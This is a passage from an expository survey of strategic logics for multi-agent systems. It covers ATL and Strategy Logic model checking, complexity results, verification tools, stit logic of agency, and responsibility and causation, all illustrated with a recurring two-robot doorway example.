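If a component can guarantee that φ eventually becomes true, it can still do so in any larger system that contains it, because the guarantee already covered everything its surroundings might do. But the claim that some run leads to φ can become false in the larger system, because the other components may never take the actions in that run.

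### Working backwards from the goal

The model-checking algorithm for ATL finds, for each part of a formula, the set of states where that part is true. It starts with the smallest parts, so when it reaches a claim about a coalition, it already has the sets for the subformulas φ and ψ.

The algorithm relies on one operation. Pre(A, X) is the set of states at which A has a joint action that forces the next state to lie in X. The three kinds of claims then work as follows:

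- For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next φ, the answer is Pre(A, X), where X is the set of states where φ is true.
- For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ until ψ), start with the states where ψ is true. In each round, add every state where φ is true and from which A can force the next state into the set collected so far. Stop when a round adds nothing.
- For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always φ, start with the states where φ is true. In each round, remove every state from which A cannot force the next state into the remaining set. Stop when a round removes nothing.

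A finite model has only finitely many states to add or remove, so the rounds always come to an end. Here are three questions about the doorway:

| Formula | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ eventually (both are across) | *both* | adds *only a* and *only b* | adds *neither* |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ eventually (a is across) | *only a*, *both* | adds *only b* | adds nothing |
| ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ always (a is not across) | *neither*, *only b* | removes *only b* | removes *neither* |

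In the first row, the robots can reach *both* in one step from *only a* or *only b*, and they can reach one of those states from *neither*. The algorithm adds the state *neither* in round 2, so two steps are enough to get both robots across.

In the second row, a can cross from *only b* because nobody competes for the doorway. From *neither*, a cannot force a move into the collected set, because b may make the same choice as a, and the system stays in *neither* if both go or both stay.

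The third row shows why one round is not enough. If b goes, it keeps a out for one step, since the next state is *neither* or *only b*. But at *only b*, b can do nothing more to stop a, so round 1 removes that state. Now b has no safe action at *neither*, because going may lead to *only b* and staying may let a across. Round 2 removes *neither*, and no states are left.

The algorithm can also produce a strategy by recording, whenever it adds a state, the joint action that justified adding it. For the first row this gives "a goes, b stays" at *neither* and "b goes" at *only a*. These actions depend only on the current state. For any ATL goal, a coalition that can guarantee the goal can also do so with strategies that need no memory of earlier states. A designer can therefore use the result as a controller, stored as a table that gives an action for each state.

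Nested claims can be stated and checked in the same way. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ eventually (both are across) means that whatever has happened so far, the robots can still both get across. The inner claim is true at all four states, so the algorithm removes no states when it checks the outer claim, and the doorway satisfies the formula.

### When neither side can guarantee its goal

At *neither*, a cannot guarantee that it ever gets across, and b cannot guarantee that a never does, so the doorway game is not determined. Turn-based games are determined for all the goals discussed here, which is why one robot could always guarantee its goal in the versions of the doorway game where a robot sees the other's choice first.

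If a model checker finds that an intruder cannot guarantee reaching a server, that doesn't show that the defenders can keep the intruder out, as with containment in a single step. The designer has to check the defenders' guarantee as a separate formula.

The outcome of a sabotage game can depend heavily on the rule for simultaneous moves. In these games, a runner moves along the edges of a graph towards a goal while an opponent, the demon, deletes edges. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) models them with both turn-based and simultaneous moves. In the simultaneous version, if both players choose the same edge, their moves cancel out, much as the robots block each other. If the graph has a single edge, from the start to the goal, a runner who moves first in a turn-based game wins immediately. In the simultaneous game, both players can choose only that edge, so their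 moves cancel in every step and the runner never reaches the goal. The older logic for sabotage games needs a different formula for each order of play and doesn't cover simultaneous moves. In ATL and its extensions, the designer can change the model and check the same formula.

### What checking costs

Checking an ATL formula of length ℓ on a model with m entries in its transition table (9 for the doorway) takes time proportional to m × ℓ. Repeating Pre could take longer, since every round might read the whole table. Alur and colleagues avoid this by splitting each step into two moves, in which A openly chooses its joint action and the other agents then reply. A can guarantee the same things in this new game, because agents that don't randomise lose no guarantees by choosing first. A known algorithm solves such turn-based games in time proportional to their size.

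The bound is less helpful in practice because the table can be enormous. With 20 agents and two actions each, every state needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a model with 1,000 states has more than a billion. In a survey of temporal logics for games, Laroussinie describes a shorter format that uses a list of tests to determine the next state. For 20 robots in front of the doorway, the list could have 21 lines: "if robot 1 goes and the others stay, only robot 1 is across", the same for each other robot, and "otherwise nobody is across".

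The short list takes up little memory, but the algorithm can no longer look up the results of a joint action in a table. It has to search for a joint action of A that works against every reply. The problem is solvable in polynomial time with the full table but is complete for Δ₃ᵖ with the list, and computer scientists believe Δ₃ᵖ to be harder than NP. The algorithm could rebuild the table from the list, but the table would again have a million entries.

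The number of states grows in a similar way. A program with 30 yes-or-no variables can have 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. When the variables also describe the moves, a single application of Pre can take exponential time, even for a program that is allowed to guess, according to Alur and colleagues. The problem gets no easier when agents see only part of the state. For compactly described systems of that kind, ATL and its extension ATL* are equally hard to check, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026).

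The number of states can also grow exponentially when agents change the system itself. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) gives the example of a security engineer who permanently removes connections in a computer system so that a user can't reach the administration module. An ordinary concurrent game model would have to record in each state which connections remain, and 40 connections allow 2⁴⁰ combinations. The paper's logics work on the original graph instead. Model checking is PSPACE-complete if only one agent changes the graph, either by adding connections or by removing them. If one agent adds connections while another removes them, the best known algorithm needs exponential memory.

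Many model checkers store a set of states as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph that represents a logical condition and shares its repeated parts. They can then apply Pre to whole sets at once instead of listing states one by one. This can save a lot of time and memory when the system has a regular structure, but it doesn't improve the worst case.

Laroussinie reports that satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete for coalition logic, is EXPTIME-complete for ATL. Checking whether a list of ATL requirements is consistent therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. The designer must first decide which agents exist, because consistency can depend on that choice. Suppose the requirements are that agent a can guarantee "p or q" after one step, but cannot guarantee p and cannot guarantee q. No standard model with a as its only agent satisfies them, because a's action alone would settle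 which of p and q comes true, but they are easy to satisfy once there is a second agent.

### Goals that combine several conditions

ATL* removes ATL's restriction on where temporal operators can appear, so a formula may combine any number of them after a single coalition operator. Alur and colleagues give the example of a system that either receives only finitely many requests or grants infinitely many, a property that ATL can't express.

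In the doorway example, robot a can't guarantee that it ever gets across, because b might go whenever a does, but ATL* can express a conditional guarantee. If b stays infinitely often, a can get across by going in every step, since b can't cross while a keeps going and a crosses the first time b stays. The formula is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ (if always eventually (b has just stayed), then eventually (a is across)). To use it, the designer must record the latest joint action in the state, because the robots remain in *neither* whether they block each other or both wait.

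Under a *fairness* assumption, an agent won't ignore one of its options forever. Alur and colleagues give special algorithms for these assumptions, so the designer can avoid the full complexity of checking ATL*. With w assumptions of the simplest kind, checking takes time at most proportional to m² × w³ × ℓ.

Goals in ATL* may also require memory. Suppose a robot in a corridor must visit the storeroom on the left and the charger on the right. It has to go left on one visit and right on another, but the corridor is the same state both times, so a robot whose strategy depends only on the current state would always go the same way.

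Checking whether a model satisfies an ATL* formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. For formulas up to a fixed length, the time is polynomial in the size of the model. The long running time comes from translating the goal into an automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state and tracks which parts of the goal are still open. The algorithm pairs each state of the model with a state of the automaton and then solves a *parity game* on the pairs. Every pair has a number, and the coalition wins a run if the smallest number that comes up infinitely often is even.

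If all runs end, the problem is simpler. The algorithm discards every pair in which the system has stopped and the goal is not met, and then applies the same removal procedure as for "always". Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, implemented both methods and found that the one for finite runs was faster, often by several orders of magnitude.

They also measured the effect of longer formulas by checking, on a model with about 1,000 states, whether two agents could make a counter reach each of n values. The time grew roughly linearly with n up to 11 and exponentially from 12 on. From n = 19, every program they used to build the automaton ran out of resources. The worst case can therefore arise even with a small model and a formula only a few lines long.

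Numerical goals don't necessarily make checking harder. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds conditions on long-run averages, such as the average energy a robot uses per step. When the conditions limit only one such average, checking remains 2EXPTIME-complete.

### What ATL cannot express

ATL and ATL* can express that a coalition has a strategy, but they can't name that strategy or refer to it later in the formula. When one coalition operator is nested inside another, all agents can choose new strategies at the inner operator.

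Laroussinie shows the problem with a server that must handle requests from several clients. The intended requirement is that the server has one strategy under which each client, by its own efforts, can get its request granted. Three attempts to write this in ATL or ATL* fail:

- "The server can guarantee that always, if client i has made a request, client i can guarantee that it is granted." The inner claim drops the server's strategy, so the client would have to force a grant from a server that may do anything.
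- The same formula with "the server and client i together can guarantee" as the inner claim. The server may now choose a different strategy for each client, and these may conflict.
- "The server and all the clients together can guarantee that every request is granted." This assumes that the clients cooperate with one another.

Laroussinie describes an additional operator that keeps the strategies already chosen, so each client's claim depends on the one strategy the server has adopted.

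A related difficulty is that a joint guarantee holds only while every member of the coalition follows the plan. Enqvist and Goranko illustrate this with sheep and wolves that must cross a river in a boat for two. If wolves outnumber sheep on either bank, they eat the sheep there. In ATL one can state that all the animals together can cross without any sheep being eaten, but the plan may give the wolves a chance to abandon it halfway and eat some sheep. *The temporal logic of goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (Enqvist and Goranko, 2021) uses formulas that give goals to several coalitions at once. Such a formula can require a single plan for all the animals that gets everyone across, and also require that the sheep's part of it guarantees, whatever the wolves do, that no sheep is eaten before everyone has crossed.

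Their logic also shows that it can matter whether strategies depend on past actions or only on past states. Suppose agents 1 and 2 together must keep p true forever, and agents 1 and 3 together must keep q true forever. Both stay true as long as all three agents follow the plan. If agent 2 or agent 3 abandons it, the next state is the same whichever agent it was, and agent 1 must then choose whether to preserve p or q. Agent 1 can choose correctly if it sees the actions, but if it sees only states, it can't tell which agent broke the plan, so it doesn't know whether its remaining partner is helping to preserve p or q. The doorway example has the same ambiguity, since *neither* can follow *neither* in two different ways.

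### Strategy Logic

*Strategy Logic* gives strategies names. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it in 2007 for two players who take turns, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it to any number of agents acting simultaneously. It has three additional expressions:

- ∃x means "there is a strategy x such that".
- ∀x means "for every strategy x".
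- (a, x) means "agent a follows x".

With only two agents, the ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ eventually (a is across) becomes

∃x ∀y (a, x)(b, y) eventually (a is across).

This is false at *neither*. If we swap the first two parts, we get

∀y ∃x (a, x)(b, y) eventually (a is across),

which is true. For any fixed strategy of b, there is a strategy for a that does the opposite of b in the first step and gets a across within two steps. The second formula is true exactly when b can't guarantee that a never gets across, so the doorway game is undetermined because these two formulas differ.

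Strategy Logic can also require two agents to follow the same strategy. The formula

∃x (a, x)(b, x) eventually (a is across)

is false at *neither*. Both robots have seen the same sequence of states, so the shared strategy tells both to go or both to stay. Each time, they remain in *neither*. Two copies of the same program can therefore never get through the doorway, although ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ eventually (a is across) is true. A designer who plans to install one program on every robot should check the formula with the shared strategy. The copies can succeed only if something tells them apart, such as a serial number that the program reads, or if they toss coins.

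This greater freedom makes formulas harder to check. Mogavero and colleagues prove that checking time is still polynomial in the size of the model, but that each additional switch between ∃ and ∀ can add another exponential. A formula of length n with three switches may thus need something like 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) steps. No fixed number of exponentials is enough for all formulas, so the problem is called *non-elementary*. *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (2017) recalls that consistency is undecidable for Strategy Logic, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a list of requirements is consistent.

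Restricted versions of the logic, called *fragments*, are easier to check. In the *one-goal* fragment, a single goal follows each list of strategies, as in the formulas above. Checking this fragment has the same complexity as checking ATL*, because a strategy's choice at any point needs to depend only on what the other strategies prescribe at that same point. The algorithm can therefore handle actions one step at a time. In the full logic, the right choice now may depend on what another strategy would have prescribed in a situation that never arises.

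An even smaller fragment allows only one temporal operator per goal, as ATL does, but keeps the free choice of ∃ and ∀. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues prove in *Strategy logic with simple goals* that checking this fragment is complete for polynomial time, as it is for ATL. The table gives the complexity for models written out in full.

| Logic | Example at the doorway | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
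| ATL | a can guarantee that it eventually gets across | polynomial (m × ℓ) |
| Strategy Logic with simple goals | for every strategy of b, a has one that gets it across | polynomial |
| ATL* | a can guarantee that it gets across if b stays infinitely often | 2EXPTIME |
| One-goal Strategy Logic | if b stays infinitely often, a has a winning reply to every strategy of b | 2EXPTIME |
| Strategy Logic with combinations of goals | a has one strategy under which b can get across and can also stay out | between 2EXPTIME and non-elementary |
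| Full Strategy Logic | goals that contain further choices of strategy | non-elementary |

Only the first two logics in the table can be model checked in polynomial time, so a designer should use the least expressive logic that fits the requirement. The choice also matters within a single tool. The one-goal checker can handle simple goals, but *Towards a Model Checking Tool for Strategy Logic with Simple Goals* (Malvone and Stranieri) shows that the dedicated ATL checker uses less time and memory on formulas that belong to ATL.

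### Tools and the systems they have handled

MOCHA, by Alur and others, was the first of these tools to check ATL. MCMAS, the best known today, builds the full model from an input file that describes each agent separately, with its variables, its actions and the rules for changing the variables. If a coalition can guarantee the goal, MCMAS can also return a strategy. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses this feature to produce plans for agents that look for treasure on a grid.

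MCMAS has extensions for parts of Strategy Logic, including a one-goal version. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared the one-goal version with their own tool on a scheduling problem, in which several processes wait for a shared resource and each must be able to guarantee that it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | One-goal MCMAS | Tool of Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli |
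|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.15 s | 0.94 s |
| 4 | 49 | 234 s | 3.2 s |
| 6 | 257 | 60,851 s | 21 s |

One-goal MCMAS took almost 17 hours for 257 states. Part of the gap comes from the more general logic it supports, and part from newer methods for building automata and solving parity games. The comparison doesn't show how MCMAS performs on ATL formulas, for which it uses an algorithm that needs much less computation.

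Tools can check far larger models when runs are finite. On a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, the new tool checked whether a coalition could make a counter reach its maximum. Using binary decision diagrams, it checked a model with more than 3 million states in under an hour and a half. A version that listed the states one by one took over 27 hours on a model with almost 500,000.

The same tool handled a model of a cyberattack with more than a million states in under an hour. An attacker tries to take over five servers while two defenders share a budget for countermeasures. The tool searched for the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee that a server is not compromised at the end of a ten-step attack, and found it to be 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders used to judge how suspicious a server looked. These guarantees apply to the model, which simplifies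 the defenders' situation. Real defenders see only part of what the attacker does, but the model lets their strategies depend on everything and compensates by restricting which countermeasures they can take at each level of suspicion.

STV searches for strategies when agents have incomplete information. *VITAMIN* (2024) describes a modular tool that selects the most efficient checking method it has for a given model and formula. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) adds a module to VITAMIN that looks only for simple strategies, on the grounds that people and machines with limited resources can't follow a table with millions of entries. Limiting complexity makes the resulting strategies more useful but harder to find. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), finding a suitable strategy is the main bottleneck in practice.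 Once the tool has a candidate strategy that needs no memory, it can delete every transition the strategy rules out and check the goal on what remains.

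## Stating who brought a result about

ATL and Strategy Logic describe what agents can do, but after a collision or a blocked doorway people usually ask what the agents did. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next (b is not across) is true in the state *neither* whether a then goes or stays, so it doesn't describe what a did. A formula stating that a kept b out must depend on the choice a made. Philosophers developed stit logic for such statements, and computer scientists later connected it to concurrent game models.

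### Moments, histories and choices

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced stit logic in 1988 to explain which sentences describe an agent's action. Troquard (2007), in *Independent agents in branching time*, retells their example from *Moby-Dick*. "Ishmael sails on board the Pequod" describes an action of Ishmael's if it means the same as "Ishmael sees to it that Ishmael sails on board the Pequod". It does not describe his action if someone carried him aboard asleep. The analysis does not depend on intentions, so an agent can be a person or a process that chooses at random.

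A stit model is a tree of *moments* that branches only towards the future. Unlike a state, a moment never recurs, because each moment has its own past. A *history* is a complete path through the tree. The sentence "a will get across" may be true on one history through a moment and false on another, so we evaluate formulas at a moment m and a history h that passes through it.

At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories through that moment into groups that don't overlap. The choice an agent makes on h is the group that contains h, and the choice of a coalition is the overlap of its members' choices. Two conditions apply:

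- *Independence*: if we pick one choice for each agent, in any way, at least one history lies in all of them.
- *No choice between undivided histories*: if two histories still share a later moment, they belong to the same choice now.

At the doorway, robot a's choice "go" contains every history that begins with robot a going. The robots' choices combine in four ways, and each combination leads to a different next moment. There are only three possible next states, because "both go" and "both stay" lead to the same state, *neither*. The version of the doorway in which "both go" is impossible has no stit model of this kind, because it violates independence.

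### Two senses of seeing to it

The two most common stit operators are *Chellas stit*, named after the philosopher Brian Chellas, and *deliberative stit*, which John Horty and Belnap studied in the 1990s:

- [A cstit: φ] is true at m and h if φ is true at m on every history in the choice that A makes on h.
- [A dstit: φ] is true at m and h if [A cstit: φ] is true there and φ is false on at least one history through m.

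For a single step, we can read the answers from the doorway table, where a's actions are the rows and b's are the columns. Robot a has seen to it that a statement is true after the step if the statement is true in every cell of the row a chose. The following results hold in both senses.

| What the robots do | a has seen to it that | b has seen to it that | Only the two together have seen to it that |
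|---|---|---|---|
| a goes, b stays | b is not across | b is not across | a is across |
| a stays, b goes | a is not across | a is not across | b is across |
| both go | b is not across | a is not across | neither is across |
| both stay | a is not across | b is not across | neither is across |

When a goes and b stays, a gets across but has not seen to it that it gets across, since b might also have gone. The last two rows end in the same state, but when both go, each has blocked the other, and when both stay, each has kept only itself out. We therefore can't tell from the final state alone who brought the result about.

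The two operators differ on results that nobody could have avoided, such as the robots not both being across after one step. Under Chellas stit, every agent sees to this result, whatever it does, while under deliberative stit nobody does. Troquard reports that Belnap and his colleagues considered it essential that the agent could have acted otherwise. Chellas replied that an agent who sees to something also sees to everything that follows from it. Deliberative stit lacks this property. By going, a deliberatively sees to it that b is not across. This implies that the robots are not both across, but a does not deliberatively see to that. Deliberative stit is better suited to assigning responsibility, because nobody should be held responsible for a result that nobody could have avoided.

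A statement made with Belnap and Perloff's original operator, *achievement stit*, is true now if some earlier choice by the agent ensured that the result would hold now, and the agent could have chosen otherwise. This is closer to everyday talk about what someone has done, but its logic is harder to work with, so later work mostly uses the two simpler operators.

Stit can also define one-step ability. Let □φ mean that φ is true on every history through the current moment, and ◇φ that φ is true on at least one. Then A can guarantee φ after one step exactly when ◇[A cstit: next φ] is true, that is, when on at least one of these histories A sees to it that φ is true next.

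### What independence implies

According to *Connecting Logics of Choice and Change* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2012), a short list of axioms is complete for the Chellas stit of individual agents. Inevitability and each agent's operator obey the same basic laws of necessity, and every agent sees to whatever is inevitable. The remaining axiom expresses independence: if for each agent there is a history on which it sees to its own goal, there is a single history on which all of them do.

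Under this axiom, if one of a's choices contains a single history, then b has only one choice. Every choice of b must contain that history, and b's choices don't overlap each other.

Independence also implies that a can see to it that b sees to it that φ only if φ is inevitable. Suppose a does so on history h, and let h′ be any history through the same moment. By independence, the choice a makes on h overlaps the choice of b that contains h′, so some history h″ lies in both. Because h″ is in a's choice, b sees to it that φ on h″. Because h′ is in the same choice of b as h″, φ is also true on h′. So φ is true on every history through the moment.

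One agent therefore can't make another agent act within the same step. If agent a gives a command and agent b obeys, the model must include one step for the command and a later step in which b's only choice is to obey.

### Joining stit to ATL

*Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency* (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, 2006) translates ATL into stit. Since ATL is about strategies, the translation uses Horty's operator "it is strategically possible that A sees to it that φ", which is true if A has a strategy such that φ holds on every history that fits it.

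Horty treated "strategically possible" and "sees to it" as one operator because a history doesn't determine which strategy an agent followed. If agent a goes and crosses in the first step, the history fits both strategies "go until across" and "go once and then give up". A single step has no such ambiguity, since each history lies in exactly one of a's choices.

The translation replaces ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with Horty's operator and leaves the temporal operators as they are. It also replaces each basic statement p with □p, because in stit a basic statement may be true on one history through a moment and false on another. Broersen and colleagues had to make three further adjustments:

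- Time must proceed in steps, so that "next" has a meaning. Belnap and his colleagues had deliberately left open whether time is discrete or continuous.
- Once all agents have chosen, the remaining histories must all pass through one next moment. Ordinary stit requires only that some history remains.
- The ATL model must become a tree in which no agent's choices overlap. If different joint actions lead to the same state, as at the doorway, the construction makes a copy of the state for each of them.

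Discrete time and determinism restrict stit, though one can model chance by adding an agent for nature. Copying states is harmless, because no ATL formula can distinguish the copied model from the original. With these adjustments, an ATL formula is satisfiable exactly when its translation is satisfiable in a stit model. *From ATL to Stit Theory* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) works out the details for concurrent game models, using stit models that also include types of action.

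Broersen and colleagues doubt that stit can also be translated into ATL. An ATL formula is either true or false at a state, but at the starting moment of the doorway example, "a sees to it that b is not across after the step" is true on the histories where a goes and false on some of the others. ATL also doesn't allow temporal operators to be combined freely, as stit does. ATL thus corresponds to the part of stit that describes abilities and has no counterpart to the part that describes actual choices.

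### Stit on concurrent game models

Someone who already has a concurrent game model doesn't need to build a tree. Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, evaluate stit formulas on *traces*, which are runs that also list the joint action taken in each step. In their semantics, a group A sees to it that φ on a trace if φ is true on every trace that starts in the same state with the same first actions by A's members.

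At the doorway, the traces that start with "both go" and "both stay" pass through the same two states but contain different actions. The model doesn't need copies of *neither*, and a designer can use it to ask both what the robots could do and what they did.

Boudou and Lorini prove that a formula is satisfiable on these models exactly when it is satisfiable on stit trees with discrete time. They had to drop determinism for this result, because in stit all the agents' choices together may leave several next moments open. They also assume that the truth of a basic statement depends only on the moment, as it does in most logics of branching time.

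### Joining stit to dynamic logic

The *Dynamic Logic of Agency*, which Herzig and Lorini, in *A dynamic logic of agency I*, presented in 2010, starts from named actions. Its basic operators describe the performance of an action and what is inevitable, and it defines the powers of agents and coalitions from these. Instead of taking "a sees to it that b is not across" as basic, we can write:

a goes, and □(if a goes, then b is not across in the next state).

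If we replace "a goes" at the start with "◇(a goes)", the formula states that a can guarantee the result. When the formula doesn't specify the action, the definition needs a list of all the actions agent a might take, joined by "or". Herzig and Lorini reconstruct stit in this way. The translation needs names for actions, which stit lacks, but with them the logic can also express how an agent brought a result about.

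Van Benthem and Pacuit explain why dynamic logic, in turn, needs stit's division into choices. In a diagram of states and transitions, two arrows leaving the same state may represent two options for an agent, or two things that may happen whichever option it takes. For example, when a goes at *neither*, one arrow leads to *only a* and another to *neither*, and a can't choose between them. The diagram doesn't distinguish the two kinds of arrows, but stit's division does, so van Benthem and Pacuit propose to treat an action as an event plus a record of who controls it.

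### Why groups make reasoning harder

Stit logics differ greatly in how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Troquard proves that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete for individual agents without temporal operators. This means that a program that may guess can solve it in exponential time, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem that can be solved this way. The more general results come from Boudou and Lorini and from Ciuni and Lorini's *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic* (2018). In the table, CTL* is the extension of CTL that allows temporal operators to be combined freely.

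| Who can see to something | Temporal operators | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| single agents | none, or only "next" | NEXPTIME-complete |
| single agents | all those of CTL* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| single agents and the group of all agents | "always" for the future and the past | finite list of axioms; decidability still open in 2018 |
| every group, with at least three agents | none needed | undecidable; no finite list of axioms |

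Boudou and Lorini obtained the 2EXPTIME result by turning a formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the formula's tree-shaped models, and checking whether the automaton accepts any tree. CTL* without agents is already equally hard, so adding operators for what single agents see to doesn't increase the worst-case complexity.

Group stit is undecidable even if no group has more than two members, whereas the satisfiability problem for coalition logic, which also covers groups, is only PSPACE-complete. In coalition logic, each operator states that a group has a suitable choice and shifts evaluation to the next state. In group stit, evaluation can stay at the same moment while a formula holds fixed the choices of a and b, then those of b and c, then those of a and c. The choices of three agents form a cube, and fixing two of them leaves one line of the cube. By combining steps along lines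 in all three directions, formulas can describe patterns so complicated that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a cube with the described pattern exists.

Van Benthem and Pacuit trace the difficulty to independence, which requires every combination of choices to exist and so makes the table of choices a complete grid. Formulas about complete grids can encode the computations of a Turing machine. If some combinations may be missing, the laws connecting the agents disappear and the logic becomes much simpler. Missing combinations can also give us information about correlations. In the doorway where "both go" is impossible, for example, if a goes, we can infer that b stays.

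The undecidability comes from combining independence with operators for overlapping groups, not from independence alone. Van Benthem and Pacuit were unsure whether two-player tables are already too complex, but with two players the logic reduces to stit for single agents, which is decidable. With three players, fixing the choices of everyone except agent a means fixing the choices of a pair, which brings back the undecidable logic.

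These results concern whether a list of requirements has any model. An investigator who has a finite model and a record of what happened has a much easier problem. To check whether agent a saw to some result in one step, the investigator only needs to look at the outcomes in the row that a chose.

### Responsibility for a joint result

Sometimes no individual agent saw to a result, but people still want to know who is responsible for it. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines three kinds of responsibility for agents that each follow a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions. The result can be any statement about the whole run, such as "the two cars never collide".

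- An agent is *actively* responsible if its own plan made the result certain whatever the others did, and the result was not inevitable. This is deliberative stit.
- An agent is *passively* responsible if the result occurred and the agent could have prevented it with a different plan while the others kept theirs.
- An agent is *contributively* responsible if it belongs to a group whose plans together made the result certain, but would not have done so without that agent's plan.

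Parker and colleagues use the example of three men pushing a car off a cliff to motivate contributive responsibility, a notion they adapt from Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. Two men are enough to move the car. No man is actively responsible, because one man alone can't move it. No man is passively responsible either, because the other two would have succeeded without him. But any two pushing together make the fall certain, and neither could do so alone, so all three men are contributively responsible.

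The doorway gives a different answer for almost every combination:

| Joint action | Result | Actively responsible | Passively responsible | Contributively responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both go | a is not across | b | b | b |
| both go | neither is across | nobody | a and b | a and b |
| a goes, b stays | a is across | nobody | a and b | a and b |
| a goes, b stays | b is not across | a and b | nobody | a and b |

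In the third row, b is passively responsible for a's crossing, because b could have blocked the doorway. That is reasonable if responsibility means having made a difference, but praising b would be odd if it was merely switched off. In the fourth row, a's going and b's staying are each enough to keep b out, so neither robot could have changed the result alone. Parker and colleagues don't claim to capture moral responsibility, which philosophers disagree about.

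They prove that if a result occurs and was not inevitable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. They start with the group of all agents, whose plans together make the result certain, and remove agents one at a time. Because the result was not inevitable, at some point the remaining plans no longer make it certain, and the agent whose removal caused this is responsible. The argument depends on determinism, because if the result was partly due to chance, even the plans of all the agents together may not have made it certain.

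### Using responsibility to choose a plan

Parker and colleagues also apply their definitions before anyone has acted. An agent *anticipates* responsibility under a plan if the others might act in a way that would leave the agent responsible.

An agent anticipates active responsibility for a result, in a strict sense, only if it knows that its plan makes the result certain. For any bad result, an agent always has a plan under which it doesn't anticipate this responsibility. Parker and colleagues see this as a possible step towards provably safe agents, but the guarantee is weak. In their example, two vehicles at a junction both drive on and collide, and neither is actively responsible because the other could have waited.

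Avoiding passive responsibility is more useful. If every agent chooses a plan under which it doesn't anticipate passive responsibility for missing a shared goal, the group reaches the goal without needing to communicate, whenever some combination of plans would reach it. We can see this by taking a combination of plans that succeeds and replacing the agents' plans one by one with the chosen ones. No replacement can turn success into failure, because the agent whose plan was replaced would then be passively responsible for the failure, and it chose a plan that rules this out.

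This works if, for example, two agents stand beside different tables and the goal is to lift both. Each should lift its own table whatever the other does. No such plan exists in the doorway example if the goal is to get one robot across in one step. A robot may be passively responsible whether it goes or stays, because the other may do the same. The method helps when each agent has an action that is at least as good as its alternatives in every case, but it doesn't determine who should go first.

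These checks vary in computational difficulty. Deciding whether an agent is passively responsible for the outcome of given plans is NP-complete, because it may require a search through all the agent's alternative plans. For contributive responsibility, the search must also cover groups of agents, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Causes that work through other agents

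The definition of passive responsibility keeps the other agents' actions fixed, so it overlooks agents that influence a result by changing what others do. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) handle this case by turning a causal model into a concurrent game model.

A *structural causal model* consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from others. Kerkhove and colleagues give the example of a car that a distracted human and an automatic driving assistant control together, with an obstacle on the road. An obstacle detector signals to the assistant, which brakes if it gets a signal or if the human brakes. The car hits the obstacle only if both the human and the assistant keep driving. In the example, the human keeps driving, the detector signals, the assistant brakes, and the car does not hit the obstacle.

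In the simplest case, an agent's action is a cause of a result if changing the action, and letting the equations determine everything that depends on it, would have changed the result. If the detector had not signalled, the assistant would have kept driving and the car would have crashed, so the signal is a cause of the safe outcome. The assistant's braking is also a cause. Kerkhove and colleagues use a broader definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which also allows some other variables to be held at their actual values and requires the cause to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it is a cause.

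In the corresponding game, called a *causal concurrent game structure*, each agent acts after the agents it depends on. The human and the detector choose simultaneously in the first step, and the assistant chooses in the second. Each combination of actions leads to a new state, which gives 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 states. The equations also give every agent a default strategy. The assistant's default, for instance, is to respond to whatever the human and the detector have done.

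Kerkhove and colleagues claim that in the simplest case, a group's actions are a cause of a result exactly when the group has a strategy that prevents the result while all other agents follow their defaults. The detector can prevent the safe outcome in this way by staying silent. This condition is weaker than a guarantee in ATL, where the strategy would have to work even if the assistant braked without a signal.

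The claimed equivalence needs a correction, because the proof from strategies to causes doesn't check that the cause is minimal. The human and the detector as a group can also bring about a collision, if the human keeps driving and the detector stays silent. But the detector can bring about the collision without any change by the human, so the pair's actions are not a cause under the definition. The equivalence holds if we also require that no smaller part of the group's actions is already a cause.

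Whether the detector helped bring about the safe outcome depends on what we hold fixed. Under the definitions of Parker and colleagues, it bears none of the three kinds of responsibility for that outcome, because its signal makes no difference once the assistant's braking is held fixed. In the causal model, its signal is a cause. When agents respond to one another's messages or signals, an investigator should therefore hold fixed the rules by which the other agents respond, rather than the actions they happened to take. This requires knowing those rules, and a record of a single run shows only the responses that occurred.

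## Allowing for what each agent knows

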